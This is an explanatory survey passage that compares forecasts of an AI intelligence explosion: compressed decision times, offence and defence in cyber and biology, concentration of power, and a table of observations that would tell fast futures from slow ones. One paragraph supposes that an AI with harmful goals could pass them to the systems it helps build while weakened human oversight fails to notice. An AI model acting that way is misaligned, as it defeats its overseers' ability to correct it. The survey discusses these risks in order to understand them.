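MacAskill and Moorhouse use the twentieth century to illustrate the effect of fast progress on decisions. If events had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. Human thinking would not speed up along with technology, so for people it would be like living through ordinary progress while awake for only an hour and forty minutes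 a day.

AI advisers could help, but some delays come from rules that exist for good reasons. When the US drug regulator reviewed the first COVID vaccine, it had to give at least 15 days' notice of a public meeting. Governments can shorten such periods, but they would lose some of the scrutiny the periods allow.

Chan and colleagues give the fullest account of the consequences. They expect an intelligence explosion to bring benefits forward by years or decades, including cures for diseases and perhaps machines that build materials atom by atom. It would also bring dangers forward, leaving society less time to prepare for them.

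How much AI helps attackers compared with defenders would vary between fields. In computer security, AI can help defenders find and repair weaknesses about as fast as it helps attackers exploit them, although organisations may be slow to install the repairs. Biology favours the attacker more. AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. An AI that could design dangerous viruses might also arrive before anyone had good safeguards against misuse.

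Chan and colleagues also expect people to lose some of their ability to oversee AI. Researchers who no longer do the work have fewer chances to notice problems and may in time lose the skill to recognise them. An AI with harmful goals could then pass those goals to the systems it helps to build. Using other AI systems as supervisors might solve this, but researchers do not yet know how to do it reliably.

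Their third concern is power. Courts, legislatures and rival states can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A country with a small lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. Company insiders with secret access to the best models could use them to influence important officials. In the longer run, a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people to cooperate with it, so people would be less able to restrain its leaders by refusing.

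Authors who describe these years also express doubts about their forecasts. AI might surpass humans at mathematics or hacking long before it surpassed them at everything else, which would give society some warning. Even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because it would still have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators. AI could also speed up safety research and help institutions adapt. If advanced AI spread quickly to many countries and companies, none of them might gain a decisive lead, but more people who might misuse it would have access to it.

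Chan and colleagues want governments to make many decisions before an explosion, because they would be hardest to make well during one. They suggest emergency plans and possible limits on how much AI abilities may increase in a given period. They recognise that governments could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep much more control. They think that as AI takes over routine tasks, a growing share of human jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to running machines. This depends on employers continuing to pay for checks that slow down their work. Competition would push employers to cut back on these checks, though law and liability could push them to keep them.

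### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

Economic growth will be a slow and unreliable guide to the progress of automation. In Jones and Tonetti's slower future, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether the economy eventually automates everything or 3% of tasks always need people. The spread of robots, the approval of new medicines and the way companies use human reviewers should give earlier signs.

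| Observation | Evidence for the fast accounts | Evidence for the slow accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of economic tasks that people do | It halves within ten years | It keeps halving about every 40 years |
| US economic growth | Above 6% by the early 2030s | Still below 3% in the 2040s |
| Robot production | Robots do most of the work of making robots, and their number doubles every year or two | Production grows, but assembly and repairs still need many people |
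| New medicines | Approvals rise severalfold within a few years | Many more drugs enter trials, but approvals rise slowly |
| Laboratories with far more AI researchers but no extra equipment | Discoveries speed up about tenfold | Discoveries speed up two- or threefold, then wait for equipment |
| Use of new AI abilities outside AI companies | Most firms reorganise their work within a year or two | Firms take decades to reorganise |
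| Human oversight | People review fewer decisions, mostly after AI has acted | More jobs consist of directing and checking AI |
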